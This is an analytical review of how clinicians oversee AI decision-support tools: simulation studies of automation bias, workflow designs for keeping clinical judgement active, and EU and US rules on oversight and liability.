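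Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report where 19 intensive care physicians looked during the same six cases. These were evidently 19 of the 38 participants in Festor and colleagues' study, in which the eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 people. Both papers report that 13 of the 19 were men and give the same ethics approval number, and their average gaze counts differ by less than 1%. Because the papers describe one experiment, their results don't independently confirm each other.

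Only six of the 19 physicians with usable gaze data were senior, compared with about 15 of the 19 without it. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence of bias from the missing data, but the gaze results mainly describe junior physicians.

The glasses counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew 962 fixations on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so the physicians did notice that something was unusual. Nearly all of the extra looking went to the recommendation itself. Beside it were four explanations:

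- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the risk of death in the short term
- the five items of patient data that mattered most
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

An explanation drew 94 fixations on average with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, and Nagendran and colleagues say they had too few participants to detect a real one. Physicians rated the explanations fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

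The experiment can't show whether explanations help physicians reject bad advice, because every physician saw them. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so even a careful reader could not have found signs of a faulty calculation in them. The gaze data showed no clear sign that these physicians consulted the explanations when a recommendation looked wrong, which weakens the argument that doctors will do so.

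The physicians also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians weren't trying to work out why the advice might be unsafe. But the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may not have needed a second look to reject an extreme one. A recommendation that was only somewhat too high would have tested this better.

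### An emergency during an operation

The Imperial physicians made their decisions alone and without a time limit, taking five to six minutes per case. *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) studied German anaesthetic teams under more pressure. Fourteen teams, each with one anaesthesiologist and one nurse, took over the care of a mannequin simulating a patient already under anaesthesia for an appendix removal. Two minutes later, the patient's heart rate rose and oxygen level fell. The cause was malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs that can become life-threatening within minutes. Its early signs fit many other conditions. Treatment requires stopping the anaesthetic gas and giving a drug called dantrolene. The simulated patient remained in danger until the team ordered dantrolene.

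Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned seven of the teams to use Cassandra, a prototype that appeared on a screen above the patient. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, Cassandra displayed the symptoms of that diagnosis in boxes, which were green for symptoms the patient had, grey for absent symptoms, and blue for symptoms the team should check. It listed the six most likely alternative diagnoses below the boxes. A researcher in the next room updated the boxes by hand, so they may have tracked the patient's symptoms more reliably than a real product would.

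In the teams without Cassandra, the anaesthesiologist often phoned a senior physician early on, and the nurse could hear only one side of the call. Anaesthesiologists mostly used these calls to report a diagnosis they had already made, and in five of six teams the calls did not influence it. With Cassandra, nurses took a larger part in the diagnosis by operating the screen, reading symptoms aloud and giving opinions. In one team, the nurse counted the green boxes to persuade a hesitant anaesthesiologist to commit to the diagnosis. All seven Cassandra teams ordered the blood test that makes the diagnosis more reliable, whereas many of the other teams decided before they had it.

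This matters for control because a nurse who can follow the reasoning can also object to it. But most Cassandra teams consulted the screen before they phoned the senior physician, so they got an outside opinion later. A nurse and a doctor reading the same screen could make the same mistake. The experiment didn't test that because the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice.

Cassandra also had a drawback. Teams without it turned off the anaesthetic gas very quickly, on suspicion alone, while teams with it did so later because they concentrated on getting the diagnosis right. Turning off the gas is a sensible precaution even if the suspicion is wrong, since another drug can keep the patient asleep. Nothing on the screen advised waiting, so an audit of accepted and rejected advice would not have found the delay. Wolf and colleagues suggest displaying such low-risk steps next to the symptoms.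 They saw the delay on video but give no timings, so its length is unknown.

Teams took about as long to reach a final diagnosis with Cassandra (545 seconds on average) as without it (519 seconds). Wolf and colleagues count this as a sign of efficiency, but seven teams per group are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published averages, runs from about four minutes faster with the tool to five minutes slower, a very wide range in an emergency of this kind.

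### A chatbot and a child with ketoacidosis

Nurses who used Cassandra reported a lower workload (7.7 on a standard questionnaire) than nurses who didn't (10.7). The difference for anaesthesiologists was smaller and could be due to chance. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about a different tool. Twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team that treated a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. They could consult a GPT-4 chatbot with access to the current guidelines.

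On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty, −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. It could recite the guidelines correctly, but it needed precise, up-to-date figures from the team. It also gave long answers that the specialists had to filter and check when they were busiest. They complained that it couldn't take in subtle signs such as a change in the child's breathing.

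Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased cognitive load, the mental effort the case required. Their evidence is what the specialists said in debriefings and in a user-experience questionnaire. They report no workload scale and no comparison with teams that worked without the chatbot, so the size of any increase is unknown. The participants had all helped to prepare the Italian guidelines on this condition, so they probably had less to gain from a chatbot than almost anyone else. A general paediatrician on a night shift might find it helpful enough to justify the typing. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may give shorter answers, but someone would still have to enter the figures.

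Data entry may explain why the results on workload differ. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians reported less mental effort with AICare, which analysed the health record directly. Cassandra's boxes also changed without any typing by the team. The comparison is loose, because the clinicians using AICare worked on tasks in which no patient was deteriorating in front of them. A doctor who has to keep entering figures into a tool has less attention left for the patient, and so less chance of noticing when the tool is wrong.

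### Why real wards may give different results

All these samples are small. Festor and colleagues report that physicians would have stopped 83% of unsafe doses, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 91%. They calculated the interval as if the 76 decisions were independent, but each physician made two of them, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat greater. The physicians were also largely those who happened to be available at one London hospital trust.

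The physicians may well have expected a trick. They knew that nobody had tested the AI on new patients, and they wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. After every recommendation, a researcher asked whether they would stop it, a question that doctors on a real ward have to think of themselves.

Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to find the minimum rate at which physicians follow dangerous advice. Festor and colleagues agree that this could make the stopping rate too high. The physicians also set their own dose before seeing the AI's and were not in a hurry, which may have made them more resistant to bad advice. However, intensive care physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. They may therefore have been less sure than usual what a dangerous hourly dose looks like, which could have lowered the stopping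 rate. Overall, 83% is more likely to be too high than too low for a busy ward.

A third of the recommendations were unsafe, about the same share as in the mammography experiment and far more than a hospital would tolerate. Researchers use such high rates to get enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency decisions with 35 clinicians, used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. That rate was meant to produce enough errors for this purpose, but not so many that clinicians would stop trusting the system.

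The rate of unsafe recommendations affects what clinicians learn from checking. Suppose only 2% of recommendations on a real ward were unsafe and physicians stopped advice at the same rates as in London. Among 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one stop in eighteen would prevent an unsafe dose. After some months, physicians might well object less often, and they would then miss more of the unsafe doses. The London experiment lasted about an hour, and the anaesthetic teams used Cassandra once, so neither study could show such a change.

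### What only a live ward can test

A simulated ward works well for testing the tracking condition, which requires that treatment would change if the relevant reasons changed. Researchers can present the same patient twice and change one fact, whereas no two real patients differ in only one respect. The Imperial experiment changed the advice. Another experiment could keep the advice the same and change the patient's wishes, for instance by adding a refusal of intensive treatment to the handover note, and see whether the physician's orders change.

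The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight are harder to cover.

| Condition | In a simulated ward | On a live ward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Testable if the hospital's own software runs in the simulation | Shows whether a rejected order really stops |
| Epistemic access | Planted errors show whether clinicians recognise bad advice | Shows whether they have the time and information to check |
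| Self-control | Researchers can stage interruptions and stress | Shows the effects of night shifts and months of routine |
| Fitting intentions | Hard to test, because nobody faces a lawsuit or loses a bonus | Real incentives are present, but motives are hard to observe |

The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. A simulation can show whether a night doctor misreads a score, but not whether anyone on the hospital's sepsis committee would accept responsibility for the threshold. Researchers also need long observation in real care to study loss of skill, effects on patients' health, and whether clinicians open the tool at all. Physicians in the Berlin trial seldom opened it.

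Researchers cannot ethically plant a dangerous dose in a live ward, so they have to wait for the tool's own errors and then establish that they were errors. If 2% of the tool's recommendations were unsafe, researchers would need about 3,800 recommendations to observe as many unsafe ones as the Imperial team produced in 228.

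## Workflow designs meant to keep the clinician's judgement active

If doctors accept wrong AI advice in a simulation, their hospital can train them or change the workflow, which includes what appears on the screen, when it appears, and what the clinician must do before treatment starts. Researchers have proposed five main workflow designs.

| Design | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do | Problem it targets |
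|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The patient's record, and the output only afterwards | Record a judgement, then keep or change it | Starting from the software's answer |
| Reflection machine | The output, then questions about the planned decision | Think the questions through before deciding | Tunnel vision and routine approval |
| Pause or confirmation step | The output, then a delay or an extra box | Wait, or confirm the choice | Hasty clicks |
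| Abstaining tool | An output only when the tool's confidence is high | Decide unaided in the other cases | Answers the tool is likely to get wrong |
| Information or criticism only | Risks, facts or objections, but no recommended treatment | Make a plan and weigh the information | Pressure to follow a recommendation |

### A judgement before the output

A doctor who sees the software's score before seeing the patient may adjust too little from it, a bias called anchoring. To prevent this, the software can withhold its output until the clinician has entered a judgement. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, mention a "merely reactive" system as one way to do this. They expect that some physicians would otherwise consult the software first and then construct a diagnosis to match its output.

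The design works better for planned work, such as reading a scan, than for alerts. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert knows that the score has passed the threshold, even if the number is hidden. The hospital could send a neutral request to review the patient instead, but doctors would soon learn what the request meant.

Columbia DBMI describes research in which physicians deferred less to a language model if they had formed their own judgement first, which supports having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output. The London intensive care physicians and the dermatology physicians who used CORA also judged first, but because everyone in those two studies did so, neither study could measure how much the order helped. Even after judging first, the dermatology physicians sometimes gave up a correct answer when CORA contradicted it.

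Committing to an answer may also make people defend a wrong one. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 10% wrong advice, clinicians who accepted 95% of the correct advice and rejected 30% of the wrong advice made 115 errors. Suppose judging first raises the share of wrong advice they reject to 60%. If they still accept 95% of the correct advice, they make 85 errors. If they accept only 90% of it, they make 130 errors, so the design has increased total errors even though it reduced automation bias.

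The clinician also has to assess every case in full, which is work the tool might have saved. A doctor in a hurry could get around the design by typing the first diagnosis that comes to mind. The double check that the Berlin kidney researchers suggested would at least save time afterwards, since the doctor would see a warning only when they seemed to have missed a risk.

### Questions from a reflection machine

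A reflection machine is a second program that runs beside the decision-support tool and questions the decision the clinician is about to make. Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose one for doctors who treat chronic low back pain. The program would receive the patient's information and the tool's recommendation. It could also receive data on the physician's behaviour, such as how long they took to decide. It would base its questions on three things:

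- the weakest evidence for the decision the physician has accepted
- the strongest evidence for the alternative
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation

One example comes from the Netherlands, where a decision tool uses patients' questionnaires to estimate who will benefit from back surgery. A 40-year-old man had been in pain for over a year. He took morphine, couldn't work and felt depressed. The pain spread to both legs after he had walked 500 metres and went away when he rested. He tended to lean forward and found walking downhill harder than uphill. The tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the orthopaedic surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment.

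The patient became more positive, but the pain stayed. A physiotherapist in the programme then thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, and a scan confirmed it. Three months after an operation, he had no symptoms. Haselager and colleagues argue that a reflection machine could have prompted the physiotherapist's question earlier.

For this man, the program might have displayed a note that leg pain which stops at rest favours surgery, and a question about why nobody had ordered a scan. The plan is to use probabilities to separate strong evidence from weak. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose that leaning forward is six times as common among patients who benefit from surgery as among those who don't, and that the tool has not taken it into account. Including it would raise the odds of benefit from 28:72 to 168:72, and so the probability from 28% to 70%.

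In the real case, a person asked the useful question, and Haselager and colleagues already knew the diagnosis when they chose the example. A program could have asked about the man's posture only if somebody had entered that information. A program that drew on the same questionnaires as the decision tool might have missed the same things. The questions would also appear when the recommendation was right. If the 28% estimate was accurate, 72 of 100 patients with that estimate would not benefit from surgery. Some surgeons might operate on them because the program's questions had made them doubt a sound decision.

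The paper proposes the questions but does not test whether they improve decisions. Haselager and colleagues want to measure over-reliance, wrong decisions in both directions, decision time, and the experience of doctors and patients. They accept that the questions will take time and effort but give no estimate. Three two-minute questions per patient would add two hours to a clinic of 20 patients. A program that monitors decision time could perhaps limit its questions to unusually quick decisions. Haselager and colleagues also warn that a complicated reflection machine would itself be a black box, and that its designers would share responsibility for the outcome.

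### Pauses and confirmation steps

A forced pause keeps the accept button inactive for a set time. In the sepsis example, a 30-second pause on each of the 144 alerts would take 72 minutes. Thirty seconds is long enough to look at the blood results but not to walk to the patient's bed. More time may not prevent many errors. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a time limit made the pathology experts' errors larger but not more frequent.

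A confirmation step slows a clinician's choice by asking for a second click or a short reason. Adding the step to acceptance works against automation bias, while adding it to overrides discourages hasty dismissals but makes acceptance the easier choice.

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a platform that adds a confirmation step when a psychologist overrides an AI system. The platform shows the AI's estimate of how severe a patient's depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are, together with evidence from the patient's voice, words and face. The psychologist can accept the estimate, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. In 480,000 simulated decisions based on 276 recorded interviews, the confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's estimates by 22.9 percentage points.

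A program simulated every clinician by drawing each choice at random from a set of probabilities, and the effect of the confirmation step was at least partly built into it. When the program drew an override whose probability was below a set limit, it recorded an acceptance instead. Suppose a simulated psychologist has a 55% chance of accepting the estimate, 30% of raising it and 15% of lowering it, and the limit is 20%. With the confirmation step, the program records every lowering as an acceptance, so the acceptance rate rises from 55% to 70%. The 22.9 points therefore reflect the program's rule and don't predict how psychologists would behave.

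Cenacchi and colleagues report that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds and conclude that the step hardly slows the work. That is computer time, and a person would need longer just to read the box. They also count it as a benefit that the step reduced upward overrides by two to three percentage points under two of the three decision styles they simulated, because needless referrals are costly. But some of those overrides could concern patients whose illness the software had underestimated, and they give no figures on whether the accepted estimates were right. They say that simulated clinicians can't reproduce expert reasoning and that a small study with real clinicians should come next.

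Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which asking real prescribers to briefly justify an override reduced inappropriate prescribing. Such a prompt helps when the alert is usually right, but for a sepsis alert that is wrong five times out of six, it would mostly slow down correct decisions.

A warning can take less of a clinician's time than an enforced step. In the 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, accuracy warnings beside the recommendations improved physicians' scores and added only the time needed to read them. The trial used written cases, so it can't show whether doctors would still read the warnings after a month on a ward.

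### Tools that leave uncertain cases to a person

An abstaining tool answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to clinicians. The design helps only if clinicians make fewer errors in those cases than the tool would have. Suppose a tool would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Its developers set it to answer the 800 cases in which it is most confident, where it makes 40 errors, and to pass on the other 200, where it would have made 60. If clinicians accept the 800 answers and make 40 errors in the other 200 cases, the total falls from 100 to 80. If those 200 cases are just as hard for people and clinicians make 70 errors in them, the total rises to 110.

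If clinicians review only 200 of 1,000 cases, at ten minutes each, they spend about 33 hours instead of 167. The saving disappears if they also check the system's answers to the other 800. If they don't check those answers, they lose practice on ordinary cases and see only the difficult ones.

The tool's confidence also has to match its accuracy. Cenacchi and colleagues measured the average gap between the probabilities their model gave and how often the condition was present. After a statistical correction, the gap was 2.8 percentage points for depression but 17.1 for PTSD, which was rare in the data. A tool with a gap that large could easily keep cases it should pass on, and the reverse. A tool can also be confident because of a false entry, such as the pulse of the patient in the next bed.

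Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, discuss proposals to adjust the tool to each physician, so that it offers a diagnosis only if its confidence is clearly higher than that physician's success rate for the disease. They object that a physician who sees such a diagnosis also learns that they have been rated less reliable than the software, which makes it harder to disagree. Physicians might also stop suggesting rare diseases, for which the risk of being wrong is greatest.

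The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related way of dividing the work. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software's risk score determined whether a second radiologist read it too, so the second readings went to the women with the highest scores. This arrangement needed fewer readings than standard double reading and still found more cancers. The trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't show how much assigning second readings by risk score contributed.

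### Information without a recommendation

The Shared CAIRE project, a collaboration between the University of York and Bradford's teaching hospitals, compared several roles for a decision-support tool in mock consultations. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, present the results in a white paper. The project tried six arrangements:

- The clinician works without AI.
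- The tool gives a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or replaces.
- The tool gives relevant information, such as the risks of each option, but no recommendation.
- The tool gives both.
- A chatbot talks to the patient and agrees on a decision, which the clinician signs off or replaces by seeing the patient.
- A chatbot talks to the patient, and the clinician reads the conversation and a recommendation before seeing the patient.

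In the study reported in the University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024), 21 clinicians each held three consultations with actors playing patients. They discussed whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin or whether a pregnant woman should have a caesarean section. The AI tool looked like part of an ordinary patient record, but the researchers had written its output in advance. The clinicians learned only afterwards that the AI was not real.

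In each specialty, the recommendation followed clinical guidance in one scenario, contradicted it in another, and oversimplified an ambiguous case in the third. In one obstetric scenario, the tool recommended a vaginal birth even though the woman had a vertical scar from an earlier caesarean at 26 weeks, which is a well-established reason to avoid vaginal birth. One doctor said this "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

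The clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having the figures at hand and being able to show them to the patient. A recommendation seemed to them too simple for a difficult case, and it might leave out what mattered to the patient, such as a previous traumatic birth. All of them expected to be liable if the patient came to harm, so they saw little benefit in a recommendation they might later have to justify rejecting.

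The clinicians liked the chatbot arrangements less. Some found the conversation too long to search for the few useful facts. In what Lawton and colleagues call the "efficiency model", the chatbot had already agreed on a decision with the patient, which was supposed to save time, but every clinician still asked to see the patient.

This is good evidence of what troubled these clinicians, but weaker evidence that information alone leads to better decisions. In four of the six scenarios the recommendation was wrong or too simple, so most clinicians who saw a recommendation saw a poor one. A tool that was usually right might have been more popular. Each clinician also tried only three of the six arrangements. Lawton and colleagues don't report how often anyone followed a wrong recommendation. Outside clinicians who read transcripts agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but the white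 paper doesn't break this figure down by arrangement.

Information can also steer a decision. One doctor who got no explicit recommendation still disagreed with the tool's output and felt that it had "exposed" a gap in their knowledge. A screen that shows the risk of a vaginal birth in large figures and the risks of another caesarean in small ones implicitly recommends an operation. The white paper similarly warns hospitals that a protocol prescribing a treatment for every diagnosis turns a diagnostic tool into one that recommends treatment.

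Clinicians disagree about whether a system should recommend an action or only present information. An intensive care doctor in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action" and wanted the data instead. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a study of emergency care, some participants found a risk level hard to interpret without a recommendation. One said that on seeing "medium risk" they would still wonder whether the system recommended the treatment. A clinician with half an hour for a patient with diabetes can work out what a risk level means, but a trauma team may not have time.

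In the randomised trial in Berlin, the tool showed a risk score without recommending a treatment. Physicians seldom opened it, partly because the score did not lead to any action. An information-only tool avoids putting pressure on the clinician, but it may also be easier to ignore.

None of the six arrangements had the tool criticise a plan that the clinician had already made. Such a tool might respond to "start insulin" by listing reasons against it for that patient, without recommending an alternative. It would have the advantages and drawbacks of both judging first and a reflection machine.

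The project also found that clinicians did not tell the actor about the AI in 41 of 53 consultations (77%). That figure probably includes consultations without AI, so the true share is lower. Most of the actors didn't mind, though some wanted to know before a decision as important as one about a birth. A patient who doesn't know about a recommendation cannot tell the doctor what it leaves out. Lawton and colleagues would leave disclosure to the clinician's discretion, except for critical decisions on a hospital list, where it would be compulsory. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want patients to know whenever clinicians use AI in their care.

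### When physician and software disagree

Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to write down what clinicians should do when they disagree with a tool, and to state that nobody expects them to defer to it. Kempt and colleagues had tried to work out when such a conflict should be called a disagreement. They describe three patients being assessed for breast cancer by a physician using software.

For one patient, the physician has copied down the wrong information about earlier treatment, and the software has it right. This is a mistake, and the physician should correct it. For another, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints. This is a malfunction, and the physician should ignore the result. For the last patient, the physician sees no cancer and the software reports an early stage. The physician can see how the software might have arrived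 at this and isn't certain enough to dismiss it. Only this conflict is what Kempt and colleagues call a meaningful disagreement. Their conditions for one come to this:

- Neither a mistake nor a malfunction explains the conflict.
- The physician can see what evidence supports the software's diagnosis, and the diagnosis is reasonable enough to take seriously.
- The physician recognises the limits of their own knowledge and has reasons for rejecting the diagnosis.
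- The physician makes the final decision, without the pressure of being blamed for having disagreed if it turns out to be wrong.

They call this last freedom the physician's "prerogative to be wrong". The physician keeps it because software cannot take responsibility for a decision.

The conditions are easier to apply afterwards than at the time. Until somebody does a biopsy, the physician may not know whether the software has found an early cancer or misread the image. Seeing the evidence may not settle the question either, since clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues missed obvious faults even when they were shown a heat map. Kempt and colleagues relax the second condition for evidence that only software can detect, such as fine patterns in a scan. A surprising result still counts if the physician deliberately had the software look for it.

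### One conflict and a second human opinion

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the software confirms the physician's diagnosis, the physician can go ahead. Otherwise, the physician consults a colleague.

*Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, from TORCH, a humanities research centre at Oxford, describes a conflict that can show how this would work. A 68-year-old patient has symptoms that could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and wants to see the patient again as an outpatient. The hospital's software gives a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission and heart tests.

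The physician first looks for a mistake by rereading the history and the drug list, then checks for a malfunction by confirming that the heart tracing and blood results are recent and belong to this patient. Suppose neither check finds a problem. The software lists the patient's age, diabetes and a slightly abnormal tracing, which are sensible grounds for concern. The physician's reasons are that the pain comes after meals and that the tracing looked the same last year. Both assessments have reasonable support, so this is a meaningful disagreement.

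The physician now asks a colleague to examine the patient. Ideally, the colleague forms an opinion before hearing either diagnosis, because the software's answer could otherwise anchor both doctors. Meanwhile, a nurse can repeat the tracing and take blood to check for heart damage, since a missed heart attack could kill the patient during the discussion.

The physician can decide even when the three opinions differ. Suppose the physician estimates a 3% chance of a cardiac event, the software 40% and the colleague 10%, and that missing an event is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Admission is then better if the chance exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The colleague also thinks the stomach is the more likely cause, but the patient should stay because 10% is above that threshold. An estimate of 2% from the colleague would have supported the physician's original plan, although the software's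 40% would still be a reason to wait for the blood results. In either case the physician decides and records the reasons.

### The price of disagreeing

The rule makes rejecting the software's advice more work than following it, because only a rejection requires a call to a colleague. Suppose a careful night doctor recognises all 120 false alerts in the sepsis example. The doctor must then make 120 calls, which at ten minutes each take 20 hours of the colleague's time. A doctor who accepts all 144 alerts makes no calls. The rule would therefore encourage automation bias, with doctors accepting alerts without examining the patients.

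Kempt and colleagues worry that a conflict puts the physician's expertise "under pressure of justification", while the software is never held accountable. But they hold that a physician needs reasons to reject the software's diagnosis if it is reasonable, just as they would to reject a colleague's opinion. They concede that this shifts the burden towards the physician, and defend it as an ethical duty to consider the evidence. They add that a physician who consulted the software, agreed with it and was wrong may deserve less blame than one who never consulted it. That may be fair, but it gives physicians another reason to agree with the software.

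In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand reply to Kempt and Nagel that agreement between physician and software should carry the same burden of proof as disagreement. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right if the physician has followed the software, or if the same misleading sign led both to the same error. In 44 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong. Where those two answers matched, Kempt and Nagel's rule would have let the error pass.

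Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with the software, especially if the hospital stored its recommendation in the patient's record. Lawton and colleagues use the term "algorithmic deference" for following the software against one's own judgement, and are most troubled by clinicians who do so to protect themselves. Adding a pause or a list of questions to the workflow will not help these clinicians, because they have already noticed the error.

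A hospital could reduce the imbalance by asking for second opinions on a random tenth of all alerts, whatever the doctor decided. That would be about 14 of the 144 and would take a colleague less than two and a half hours. These checks would show whether a doctor accepts or dismisses alerts without thinking, but they would miss most individual errors. The hospital could therefore still require a second opinion for the few decisions where a wrong choice could kill the patient and there is time to ask, whether or not the doctor wants to follow the software.

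## Legal duties of oversight and liability for errors

Clinicians who follow software against their own judgement to protect themselves are guessing what would happen if a patient sued. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) distinguishes safety law, which sets conditions that a product must meet before it reaches patients, from liability law, which decides who pays after it has harmed one. The European Union's AI Act is a safety law and does not assign liability. But it still affects liability because it requires people to oversee the software, and whoever has that task is an obvious person to blame when an error gets through.

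### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Decision-support software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow category of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk group.

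*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated copy of the law, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Developers can build the safeguards into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, and is applied here to the invented sepsis alert.

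| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect when it behaves oddly | The doctor can find out that most alerts for patients over 69 are false |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the screen warn the doctor about accepting alerts by habit |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score of 41 is not a 41% chance of sepsis |
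| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismissing the alert stops the ready-made orders |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The hospital can switch off the alert, and nurses return to screening by hand |

The developer has to provide all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every doctor on a night shift needs a switch that stops the whole system. Clause (d) requires that doctors be able to override a recommendation, but not that overriding it be as easy as accepting it. A system that takes one click to accept a recommendation and a written paragraph to dismiss it could therefore comply, unless a regulator decided that this prevented effective oversight. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it does not require a second reader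 for a scan.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises clause (b), arguing that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual contains a warning, but would struggle to prove that a doctor was unaware of the risk when making a decision. Awareness may also be too weak a remedy, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

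### What the Act requires of hospitals

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use a high-risk system. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the developer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

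Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys sepsis software said to outperform physicians. The clinic tells its physicians to review the software's output instead of fully assessing patients, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The physicians soon accept nearly all of the output. The clinic might be in breach of Article 26 of the EU AI Act, because physicians without time to think arguably lack the "necessary support". But the article doesn't mention time, and its third paragraph preserves the clinic's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight. Someone would have to decide whether support includes a minimum amount of time per alert.

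This article gives patients little direct protection. It requires hospitals to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them only if that use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage. A sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't covered, although other laws may require the hospital to tell patients about it.

### When the duties start, and whether they will

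None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts products already on the market by the new date until their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged sepsis alert from 2027 indefinitely, but in a public hospital that counts as a public authority, the alert would have to comply by the 2030 deadline.

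Hospitals already have a duty to support their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. They must now take measures that support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could reduce developers' oversight duties without changing the hospital's duties.

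The device industry had wanted much more relief from the AI Act. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* argues that device law is already rigorous, and that adding the AI Act's duties increases paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without making devices safer. The Omnibus's preamble takes the opposite view, stating that the AI Act complements device law by covering risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply. The final law moved only machinery.

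A separate reform could still remove these protections. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying device law, and Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warns that the high-risk requirements might then no longer apply to medical devices. *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, by the certification company DQS, was written before the Omnibus passed. It says that the proposal would exclude these devices from the requirements unless the Commission later brought them back in, and that negotiations were continuing. A hospital that wants the protections whatever happens could write them into its vendor contract.

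### The American test for leaving software unregulated

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
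2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives recommendations on them.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that its purpose is not to have the professional rely primarily on them.

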